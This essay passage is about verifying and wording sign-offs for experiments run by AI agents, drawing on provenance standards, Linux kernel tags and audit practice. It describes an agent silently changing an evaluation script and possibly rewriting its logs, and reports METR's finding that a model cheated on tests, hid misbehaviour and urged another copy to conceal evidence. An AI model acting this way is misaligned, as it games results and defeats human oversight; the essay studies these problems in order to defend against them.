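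4. The researcher's computer checks the signature, the hash and the nonce, and stores the token with the log.
5. Years later, a reader hashes the log again. If the hash matches the token and the signature is valid, this exact log existed by the time shown.

In *Hahn v. Wong*, the Board was not convinced by the date beside a qualified chemist's signature because nobody testified about it. A reader can check a timestamp token without relying on anyone's memory. The token also covers every character of the file, whereas someone could still alter a digit higher up a page that a colleague has signed. Signing 48 logs and 4,000 lines of code would be tedious for a colleague, but a computer can hash them all, put the hashes in a list and have the list timestamped in a few seconds.

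But the authority knows even less about the experiment than a colleague who has read the page. It will stamp the log of an invented experiment as readily as the log of a real one, and the token does not identify the person who requested it. The token shows only that the file existed by a certain date, and the file may be much older. The token is useless if the laboratory loses the log or changes it even slightly.

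If the laboratory requests all the tokens after the agent has finished, the agent has had 20 hours to rewrite its logs. A program outside the agent's control could instead stamp each log when its run ends and each version of the evaluation script as soon as it appears. Later readers would then have a timeline that includes the change in scoring.

Anyone who steals the authority's key can create backdated tokens, so nobody can then trust any token signed with that key. Adams and colleagues suggest getting tokens from two authorities as one protection. They also recommend periodically restamping old tokens, because a key that is safe today may later become too weak.

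### What a provenance record states

A timestamp does not show how a file was produced. Many machine learning researchers record this with an experiment tracker, such as MLflow, which can store each run's settings, code version, results, start and end times, and output files. The user's program determines what the tracker stores, for instance with a line that logs the final error. By default, MLflow writes to a folder on the same machine. In the test case, the agent would have written the line that logs the error, and it could also have edited the files in that folder.

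Some trackers let users change the records of finished runs. *Export data*, a guide to the tracker Weights & Biases, gives a legitimate reason for doing so: adding a setting that the user forgot to log. It also has an example that sets the accuracy of an earlier run to 0.9. Being able to edit records is convenient for someone organising her own work, but a sceptical reader can't rely on a record that its owner may have changed.

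Software security has stricter provenance records, because attackers sometimes tamper with a program before it reaches the customer. One widely used format comes from in-toto, a framework for signed statements about the steps in making software. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes the three parts of a statement: the subjects (the files it is about), a predicate type (the kind of claim) and the predicate (the claim itself). SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification, uses this format to record how a computing platform built a program.

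A laboratory could adapt SLSA's format to experiments by treating the file of scores as the product and the run as the build. For one run in the test case, the main fields would look like this:

| Field | What it would state | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The name and hash of the file of scores | Whether the scores are correct |
| External parameters | The settings that the agent supplied | Whether the settings made sense |
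| Resolved dependencies | The hashes of the code, evaluation script and test questions | Whether the list is complete |
| Builder | The platform that ran the program | Whether the platform is trustworthy |
| Start and finish times | When the run took place | Whether anyone was supervising it |

The platform normally signs the record, and a reader has to decide beforehand which platforms to trust and which keys belong to them.

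These records would expose the change in scoring, because the evaluation script would have one hash in 38 runs and another in the remaining ten. But the hashes would not show which script was right, or whether the test questions measured anything the researcher cares about. SLSA states that it does not cover code quality. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) cautions against treating a signed provenance record as proof that the work met its requirements or that a human authorised it.

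The list of dependencies may also have gaps, because its completeness is only "best effort" even at SLSA's highest build level. If the agent's program created a new evaluation script during a run, the platform might not list it. The laboratory could avoid this by accepting scores only from runs that declare the evaluation script as an input.

The 12.9% depends on how the agent filtered the data, trained models on it and scored them, but a single record covers only one of these steps. *Atlas* (2025) proposes a system for machine learning in which each step's record contains the hashes of the records behind its inputs. A reader could then trace the scores to a particular model, and that model to the filtered data.

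### Who keeps the record

Courts did not accept an inventor's own notebook as proof that an experiment worked. A log that the agent wrote and can still edit has a similar weakness, however detailed it is.

The three build levels in SLSA's *Producing artifacts* differ largely in who controls the record. Level 1 requires a record but no signature. At level 2, the platform must generate and sign the record, and the platform's users must not be able to change it easily. At level 3, the signing key must be inaccessible to any program the user runs, and the platform must generate or verify nearly every field. In the test case, the agent is the user, and if it could get the key, it could sign a record of a run that never took place.

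A log that the platform keeps at level 3 is therefore closer to a second person's notebook. It is not fully independent if the laboratory owns the platform, and an agent with administrator rights might still be able to access the key. The platform also records each run only from the outside. Its log can show that a program used a processor for 25 minutes and printed "12.9%", but the agent's code calculated that number.

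Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, argue that authors should have to submit a record of their computations that they cannot alter. Their tool, K-Veritas, starts the author's program, hashes its source files before and after the run, saves whatever the program prints, and measures processor and memory use every second. It then sends a hash of all this to an outside service, which signs it with a key the author never has.

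One published K-Veritas record covers the training of a small language model, which took 2 hours and 23 minutes on one graphics card. It lists the final error measures and 66 source files that did not change during the run. It also gives the number of runs the tool observed, which was one, and shows that it finished normally. If an agent made 52 runs and reported 48, this count would reveal the discrepancy, unless the agent made the other four outside the tool.

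K-Veritas can also record each of an agent's actions before letting it take effect. Keita and Homan think that instructing the agent to keep its own log is not enough, because a bug could cause the agent to act without making an entry.

Keita and Homan made K-Veritas and have an interest in its adoption, but they are open about its limits. Someone who controls the computer's operating system can feed the tool false measurements, and a genuine record can still describe a badly designed experiment.

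### When the score depends on how the agent got it

An evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026) shows how misleading an agent's results can be without a record of how it got them. METR wanted to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that it completes half the time. But the model often cheated, which METR defined as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task did not allow. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests.

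The estimate depended on what METR did with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest. Someone who saw only which tests the model had passed would have arrived at the highest figure.

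The model's own account of its work might not have helped. METR reported that the model sometimes concealed misbehaviour, and that incidents at OpenAI included attempts to tell another copy of the model to hide evidence. The researcher can't tell from the 12.9% alone whether the agent in the test case cheated or honestly fixed a bug in the evaluation script.

Better logs would not have settled which of METR's three figures to use, because all three come from the same attempts and METR had to judge which attempts counted as solving the task. The model's detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model METR had tested with the same setup, but it may also depend partly on how METR worded the instructions.

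METR's own independence as a witness was limited. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication because METR had received confidential information. According to METR, the understanding was that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions because of the review. It still told readers not to regard the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### Watching the work and repeating it

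A colleague could watch the agent work on the researcher's screen for 20 hours. He might notice the edit to the evaluation script if he was paying attention when those few lines appeared among thousands of others. A complete recording would let him search for it afterwards, so the main advantage of watching live is that he could stop the agent. Watching is also less informative than in a chemistry laboratory, where a witness can see the crystals himself. Most of what appears on the screen is text written by the agent or its programs.

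The colleague would learn more by repeating some of the work. In *Reese v. Hurst*, William Howerton was a convincing witness because he had run the uranium tests himself. The colleague could run one of the agent's saved programs and see what error he gets. He could also give the agent the same goal again to test whether it reaches the same conclusion, but this would not repeat the original run because the code might differ.

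The same program may not give exactly the same error twice. Training usually involves chance, for example in the model's starting values and the order of the training examples. A random seed is a number that fixes these choices. With the same seed, software and hardware, the results should be very close. They may still differ slightly because graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order, which can change the rounding, and small differences can grow during training.

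A repeat with the original seed mainly tests whether the saved code produces the recorded result. A repeat with a new seed tests whether the result depended on luck. Suppose that the error typically varies by 0.4 percentage points (one standard deviation) from seed to seed. If the agent compared one run with the filter and one without, the difference between them would have a standard deviation of

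0.4 × √2 ≈ 0.57 points.

The reported drop of 1.1 points is about 1.9 times the standard deviation of the difference between two single runs. If the filter did nothing, a gap of that size would arise by chance about 5% of the time. With five runs on each side, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to 0.4 × √(2/5) ≈ 0.25 points, and a 1.1-point drop would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

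The agent finished 48 runs in 20 hours. If it did them one after another, each took at most 25 minutes on average, and the colleague could repeat ten in about four hours. The laboratory would probably not repeat any of them if each took a week on hundreds of processors.

Any of these repeats could fail to reveal the problem with the evaluation script. Suppose a model answers a test of 1,000 questions, gets 127 wrong and leaves 13 blank. If the old script counts blanks as wrong, the error is 140/1,000, or 14.0%. If the new script leaves them out, the error is 127/987, or 12.9%. This difference accounts for the entire drop in the agent's report, even though the model has not improved.

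If the colleague repeated one of the ten affected runs exactly, he would use the new script and get about 12.9% again. After several repeats, he might be quite confident in a worthless comparison. He would notice the fault if he repeated an unaffected run with the new script, because the error would no longer match the log.

He could also write his own evaluation script from the description in the report. He would have to decide how to handle blank answers, and would probably ask what the agent had done. This takes longer than rerunning the agent's code, but it is a better test because his script won't automatically contain the same mistake.

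In the test case, it makes sense to first compare the hashes of the evaluation script and then score all the saved models with one script, since neither step requires new training. Repeating some of the training with new seeds is worthwhile only if the drop remains.

### A second AI model as a witness

A laboratory could also ask a second AI model to examine the agent's work. The model couldn't hold a signature under the FDA's reading of Part 11, but a person might want to rely on its findings. Its agreement with the agent is weaker evidence if it tends to make the same mistakes.

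Different models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. This happened substantially more often among more accurate models, and among models that share a developer or base architecture. A laboratory that picks the best available model to check its agent may therefore get one whose errors resemble the agent's.

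*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even clearer pattern in multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was correct on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but was often outvoted.

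*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of three models (GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini) on 568 forecasting questions. The correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77, where 0 would mean that the errors were unrelated and 1 that they rose and fell together perfectly. Human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

One can work out roughly what this means for someone who averages several forecasts. If n forecasters are equally accurate and each pair of them has an error correlation of r, they are worth as much as

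n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasters. With n = 3 and r = 0.77, this gives 3/2.54, or about 1.2. The second and third models together add only a fifth of what one independent forecaster would add. For three people with a correlation of 0.2, the answer is about 2.1.

None of these studies tested models on checking experiments. A model checking an experiment can open both evaluation scripts and compare them, whereas a forecaster has to guess about the future, so models may share fewer mistakes when checking experiments. But they might still share an assumption, such as that leaving out blank answers is normal practice, and then the second model would see the change and consider it harmless.

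The laboratory can improve its chances by using a model from another developer and giving it the original files but not the agent's report. An AI reviewer's most useful findings are the ones the researcher can confirm herself.

### What "understood" requires

A traditional notebook witness could usually ask the inventor to explain an unclear page. The researcher can likewise ask the agent why it changed the script, and it will probably give a fluent answer, which may well be correct. But if she can only repeat the answer, she has understood the explanation but not necessarily the script. METR's findings also show that a model's account of its own work is not always honest.

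If she understands the script, she should be able to predict what it will do in a case the agent has not explained. Suppose the new script ignores blank answers, and a model answers one question correctly and leaves the other 999 blank. Someone who understands the script will predict an error of 0%, because the only answer it counts is right. She will also see why it is unfair to compare models on this measure if one leaves more blanks than another. She can then run the case to check her prediction.

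She doesn't need to understand the agent's motive. Its written reasoning may suggest why it edited the script, but she can judge from the two versions alone how the edit affects the scores. If she can't find out why the agent made the edit, she can say so.

Demanding that she understand everything would be unreasonable. Researchers use software libraries they have never read, much as a technician relies on a chromatograph's tested software. But nobody else has used or tested the agent's 4,000 lines of code, so she has more reason to read them.

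The 12.9% depends most directly on the filter, the code that separates training examples from test questions, the evaluation script and the code that combines the runs. These might come to a few hundred lines, which she could study in an afternoon. The code that draws the graphs can probably wait. If she studies only the evaluation script and the code that combines the runs, she will understand how the agent got from the models' answers to 12.9%, but she won't know whether the models had seen the test questions during training.

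## Wording signature statements for agent-run experiments

A later reader would learn almost nothing about the researcher's 90 minutes from the word "reviewed". Linux programmers and financial auditors also sign for work they did not do, and over the years they have written longer explanations of what their signatures mean.

### What Linux developers certify

Contributors to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, email proposed code changes, called patches, to the maintainers who look after each part of the kernel. People who write, test or check a patch add tags to it, such as "Reviewed-by:" followed by their name, and the tags stay in the project's permanent history.

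Developers used some of the tags before agreeing on what they meant. Jonathan Corbet (2007), in *RFC: reviewer's statement of oversight*, noted that "Reviewed-by" had begun to appear without any discussion of what it meant. Sam (2007), another developer, replied that people kept confusing "Acked-by" with "Signed-off-by" and needed a two-line summary of each tag. A developer replying in *Re* (2007) took "Acked-by" to mean that the signer had no general objection and might have read only the patch's description.

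Linux kernel documentation's *Submitting patches* gives more exact definitions:

| Tag | What the signer claims | What the tag leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed-off-by | To have written the patch, or to have the right to pass it on under its licence | Whether the code works |
| Acked-by | To have at least reviewed the patch and accepted it | Whether the acceptance covers the whole patch |
| Tested-by | To have tested the patch successfully in some environment | Which tests, and in which environment |
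| Reviewed-by | To have reviewed the patch and found it acceptable | How closely the signer read it |

A "Signed-off-by" line refers to a short text called the Developer's Certificate of Origin. A maintainer who only forwards someone else's patch also adds this line, so a patch may carry several sign-offs from people who never worked on the code.

"Reviewed-by" refers to the "Reviewer's statement of oversight", which has four parts:

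1. The signer has carried out a technical review to judge whether the patch is suitable and ready for the kernel.
2. She has told the submitter about any problems, concerns or questions, and is satisfied with the response.
3. She believes that the patch is worthwhile and "free of known issues which would argue against its inclusion".
4. Unless she states otherwise, she does not guarantee that the patch will achieve its purpose or work properly in every situation.

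Other people can disprove some of what a reviewer's statement claims. Kernel developers discuss most patches on public mailing lists, so anyone can find out whether a reviewer raised a serious problem and then signed without getting an answer. The statement doesn't require her to say how much she read, but this matters less for the kernel than for the agent's experiment. Kernel contributors have to limit each patch to one problem, so a reviewer can usually read the whole patch, whereas the agent produced 4,000 lines at once.

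A tag applies only to the version the signer saw. According to the documentation, an author who substantially changes a patch should remove any "Tested-by" and "Reviewed-by" tags that may no longer apply.

### The kernel's rule on AI tools

*AI Coding Assistants*, in the Linux kernel documentation, says that AI agents may not add "Signed-off-by" because only humans can legally certify the Developer's Certificate of Origin. The person who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the licence, sign it, and take full responsibility for it. An AI assistant that fixes a bug must also disclose what it could not do, such as test the fix, because maintainers had been wasting too much time on untested fixes.

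*Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, asks submitters to describe the tools and prompts they used, which parts of the patch these affected, and how they tested it. It also says that people should not send a submission unless they can understand and defend all of it. The researcher has read none of the agent's code, so she could not submit it to the kernel under these rules.

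Until October 2026, the rules also asked for an "Assisted-by" tag on patches that people had written with AI. The tag originally named the model. Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* replaced the name with "LLM" (large language model) because naming products gave their makers free advertising and gave reviewers little information. Another developer, whom Brauner quoted in a later message, wanted the tag to show how much the AI had done. The suggested wordings ranged from "translate commit message" to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does".

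Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that 1,884 of the 18,533 changes in one development cycle, about 10%, had the tag. One maintainer guessed that roughly 90% of contributors used language models. The two percentages are not directly comparable, since the first is a share of changes and the second a share of people. Corbet also mentioned in a reply to Brauner that at least one maintainer deleted the tags before accepting patches. Still, many contributors evidently left the tag out. Some had never read the rule, and others feared a backlash.

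At a meeting in Prague on October 8, leading Linux maintainers agreed to drop the tag, and by early November the documentation no longer mentioned it. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* reported that the guidelines on tool-generated content would remain. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, argued that contributors should understand what they submit, whatever tools they use.

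The maintainers also review each patch with several AI models to weed out invented findings (Hackaday, *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, 2026). The person who submits AI-generated code must still review it.

### What an auditor's opinion claims

A financial auditor examines a company's accounts and signs an opinion on them. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditors of US public companies. Its *AS 3101* requires the auditor's report to state that management is responsible for the accounts and the auditor for an opinion on them. The report must also state that auditors have to plan and carry out their work to obtain "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contain no material misstatement, meaning one large enough to matter to someone relying on the accounts.

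The sample report in BerryDunn's *SAS 134 Auditors Report 2021* describes reasonable assurance as high but not absolute, and therefore not a guarantee. An older PCAOB text had auditors state that an audit includes examining evidence "on a test basis". From that phrase, readers learn that the auditors looked at a sample, but not how many invoices they read or how they chose them. Readers can accept this partly because auditors follow detailed standards and inspectors check their work. Nobody has comparable standards for reviewing an agent's experiment, so the researcher has to state how much she checked.

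Auditors also have standard ways to report that they could not check enough. If evidence is missing or the audit was restricted, PCAOB's *AS 3105* lets them qualify their opinion or decline to give one. For instance, an auditor who could not count the stock in one warehouse might approve the accounts except for that stock. An auditor who had seen as little as the researcher did would probably decline to give an opinion, and the researcher can likewise decline to vouch for the 12.9%.

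### What OpenAI's labels cover

When an internal OpenAI model tackled ten research-level mathematics problems in February 2026, the company called the results "proof attempts". In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, describes who did what. A model found the arguments, people used the same model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then wrote each argument in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. When OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October, it distinguished the formally checked proofs from results that might contain errors.

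The August results had passed the Lean check, but experts who read the nearly 250-page paper found that two of the most exciting results used existing ideas without citing them properly, Scientific American reported. The finding contradicted OpenAI's initial claim that there had been no progress on the main results for at least a decade.

Lean could not have revealed this, because it checks whether each step follows from the previous ones, not whether the idea is new. It also checks only the theorem as written in Lean, which may differ from the one mathematicians care about. A more informative label would include both the check and its limit, such as "Lean checked this proof, but nobody has searched for earlier work".

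### Five parts of a precise statement

These texts suggest five things that a signature statement should contain. All five exist in some form already, but combining them in one statement for agent-run experiments is a new proposal:

| Part | What the signer states | Existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Whether she read, tested, repeated or approved something | Linux has separate tags for testing and reviewing |
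| Object | Which files she examined, and which versions | Linux authors remove tags that no longer fit a changed patch |
| Extent | How much of each she examined | OpenAI stated that each of the ten arguments had a Lean certificate |
| Selection | How she chose what to examine | Auditors have disclosed that they examine evidence "on a test basis" |
| Omissions | What she did not examine | Auditors qualify their opinions, and AI assistants must disclose untested fixes to the kernel |

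### What the researcher could sign after 90 minutes

Suppose the researcher opened the last five runs to finish, because they were at the top of the list. She could then sign this:

> I read all five pages of the agent's report and the logs of 5 of its 48 runs. I chose the last five to finish. I did not examine anything else, including the code and the other 43 logs, and I have not checked the 12.9% error.

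She still doesn't know that the agent changed the evaluation script, and her statement doesn't reveal the change. But a colleague who reads the statement will learn that she hasn't looked at the script, and may check it before using the result. "I examined nothing else" is useful because it covers things she didn't think to list, such as the test questions.

A colleague could disprove the statement. The laboratory's file server might show that she opened only three logs, or that one of the five came from the middle of the work. The colleague could also check whether she read the logs by asking her what happened in one of the runs. By contrast, nobody could disprove "I am satisfied with the quality of this work" without knowing what she was thinking.

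A program could have picked the five runs at random in a few seconds. If she had used one and said so, a reader could work out how likely she was to miss a problem. For example, the chance of drawing none of the ten affected runs would have been 29%.

The system would add her name, the time, a hash of the report and a line about what agent-07 did.

For an approval, the statement has to name the permitted use:

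> I approve a second test of the filter, using an evaluation script that the agent cannot edit. I do not approve the 12.9% for publication or the filter for the laboratory's main model.

Others could show that this approval is defective if, for example, her laboratory's rules did not authorize her to order a second test, or her emails showed that she had told a colleague to publish the 12.9% anyway.

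A promise needs an end date and the means to keep it:

> I will answer questions about this report until December 31, 2028, and correct any errors I find in it. The laboratory will keep the code, logs and trained models until then.

She breaks the promise in the first sentence if someone asks about the ten runs and she never replies. The second sentence is false if the laboratory's storage system deletes logs after a month.

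### Stronger statements and the work they need

With more work, the researcher could sign stronger statements. For the second one in the table, suppose that the new script leaves blank answers out of the total:

| Statement | Extra work | What would prove it false |
|---|---|---|
| "A program compared the evaluation scripts of all 48 runs. 38 used version 1 and 10 used version 2. I have read neither." | About ten minutes | The computing platform's records show a third version |
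| "I read both versions of the evaluation script and the code that combines the runs. Version 2 leaves out blank answers." | Part of an afternoon | Version 2 counts a blank answer as wrong in a test |
| "I scored all 48 saved models with version 1. The average errors with and without the filter are given below." | Perhaps a few hours, if the laboratory kept the models | Someone scores the same models with version 1 and gets different errors |
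| "I read all 4,000 lines of code and all 48 logs, and compared the logs with the computing service's list of jobs. I have listed every problem I found." | 16 to 18 hours, plus the comparison | The list of jobs contains a run that has no log, and she did not mention it |

The first of these is the most useful for the effort it takes, but the researcher had no reason to think of the comparison. The laboratory could put the question on its form: "Did every run use the same evaluation script? Yes, no, or not checked." She could then honestly tick "not checked", and the next reader would know to compare the scripts first.

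Even the statement about all 4,000 lines does not claim that the filter works. She could sign "The filter lowered the error in this test" if she scored all the models with one script and the drop remained. To claim that the filter would lower the error again, she would have to repeat some of the training with new random seeds.

### Whether narrow statements let signers escape blame

A researcher who states when signing that she read no code can later say that a fault in the code was not her responsibility. If everyone in the laboratory signs this way, nobody will have checked the experiment, even though all the statements are honest.

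Linux developers avoid part of this difficulty by separating the two claims. A reviewer doesn't guarantee that a patch will work, but the person who submits AI-generated code takes full responsibility for it. The laboratory could likewise require one named person to sign the promise to answer for the result, however little anyone has read. It could also set a minimum amount of reading for each use, such as requiring someone to read the evaluation script before anyone publishes a figure. Kernel maintainers can similarly reject a submission without detailed review if its author can't defend it.

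A narrow statement also makes it harder for others to escape blame. A manager who publishes the 12.9% figure could claim that the researcher misled him if she had signed it as "reviewed", but not if she wrote that she had not checked it.

Broad wording does not necessarily make anyone more careful. According to a Tom's Hardware story reposted by SoylentNews, the maintainer Sasha Levin submitted a patch to Linux kernel 6.15 without disclosing that a language model had written all of it. Other people reviewed and tested the patch, but it slowed the kernel. Torvalds admitted that the review had been inadequate, partly because nobody had labelled the code as AI-generated. Levin later proposed the change that removed the "Assisted-by" requirement.

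### Whether anyone would read longer statements

People rarely read standard text. In a 2014 study of online software shoppers, Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen found that only one or two in every 1,000 opened the licence agreement. Readers of laboratory records have more reason to read it, but they too will skip a paragraph that is the same under every report.

The PCAOB faced a similar problem with audit reports. In 2017 it redesigned them to be easier to read and, for many companies, added "critical audit matters", those that required especially difficult, subjective or complex judgement from the auditor. Jay Clayton, then chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, said this would give investors more insight into how auditors reach their opinions, National Law Review reported. A reader learns more from a paragraph about one company's hardest estimate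 than from another explanation of reasonable assurance.

A signature statement can put the specific facts first. The researcher's statement fits on one line: "Read report and last 5 of 48 logs; no code; 12.9% not checked." Part 11 would allow a line this short, since the FDA accepts a single word as the meaning of a signature. Clicking the line could open the full statement.

Linux uses short tags and defines them in separate documents. This saves space, but it works badly for readers who don't know the definitions, and some contributors did not know the "Assisted-by" rule existed. The laboratory should therefore keep the main limit, "no code", in the line itself. It is not known whether readers would notice it, but a laboratory could test this by showing colleagues the same report with either "reviewed" or the longer line and asking them whether anyone had checked the code.

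### Whether people will sign any default text

Jeffrey Stephan signed about 400 foreclosure documents a day without reading them, and a more detailed affidavit would not have changed that. Linux developers can add a sign-off just as easily. In Git, the program they use to manage code, the command `git commit -s` adds the "Signed-off-by" line automatically. With that line, the developer certifies a legal text they may last have read years ago.

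Research on surgical checklists suggests that the same form can have different effects. In 2009, Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% in eight hospitals that introduced the World Health Organization's checklist. In 2014, David Urbach and colleagues studied 101 Ontario hospitals that had adopted checklists and found that the rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change that could be due to chance. Some staff in Ontario may have ticked the boxes without making the checks, but the hospitals there also had lower death rates to begin with, and neither study establishes why the results differed.

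The laboratory can make thoughtless signing harder by providing no default text, so that the researcher has to fill in the number of logs, how she chose them and the list of omissions. The agent should not fill these in for her, just as AI agents may not add a sign-off to a kernel patch. A researcher in a hurry could still copy last week's answers, but she might then be signing that she read logs from runs that did not exist in this experiment.

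Honest signers may also fare worse than dishonest ones. In the dispute over "Assisted-by", a developer argued in *Re* that disclosure could not be enforced, because contributors could deny having used AI and nobody could prove otherwise. The tag therefore penalised people who disclosed their AI use. Greg Kroah-Hartman, another maintainer, defended the tag at first. *Re* quotes him on contributors who might deny using AI: "if they lie, well, that's on them". He later supported removing the tag.

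The researcher has the same incentive to exaggerate if her manager prefers "48 logs" to "5 logs". But the laboratory can check her claim more easily than a kernel maintainer can tell who used AI, because the laboratory's server records which files she opened. It can also choose a few signed statements at random each month and have a colleague ask the signers to explain something from the logs they listed. These checks will work only if people can write "5 of 48" without getting into trouble.
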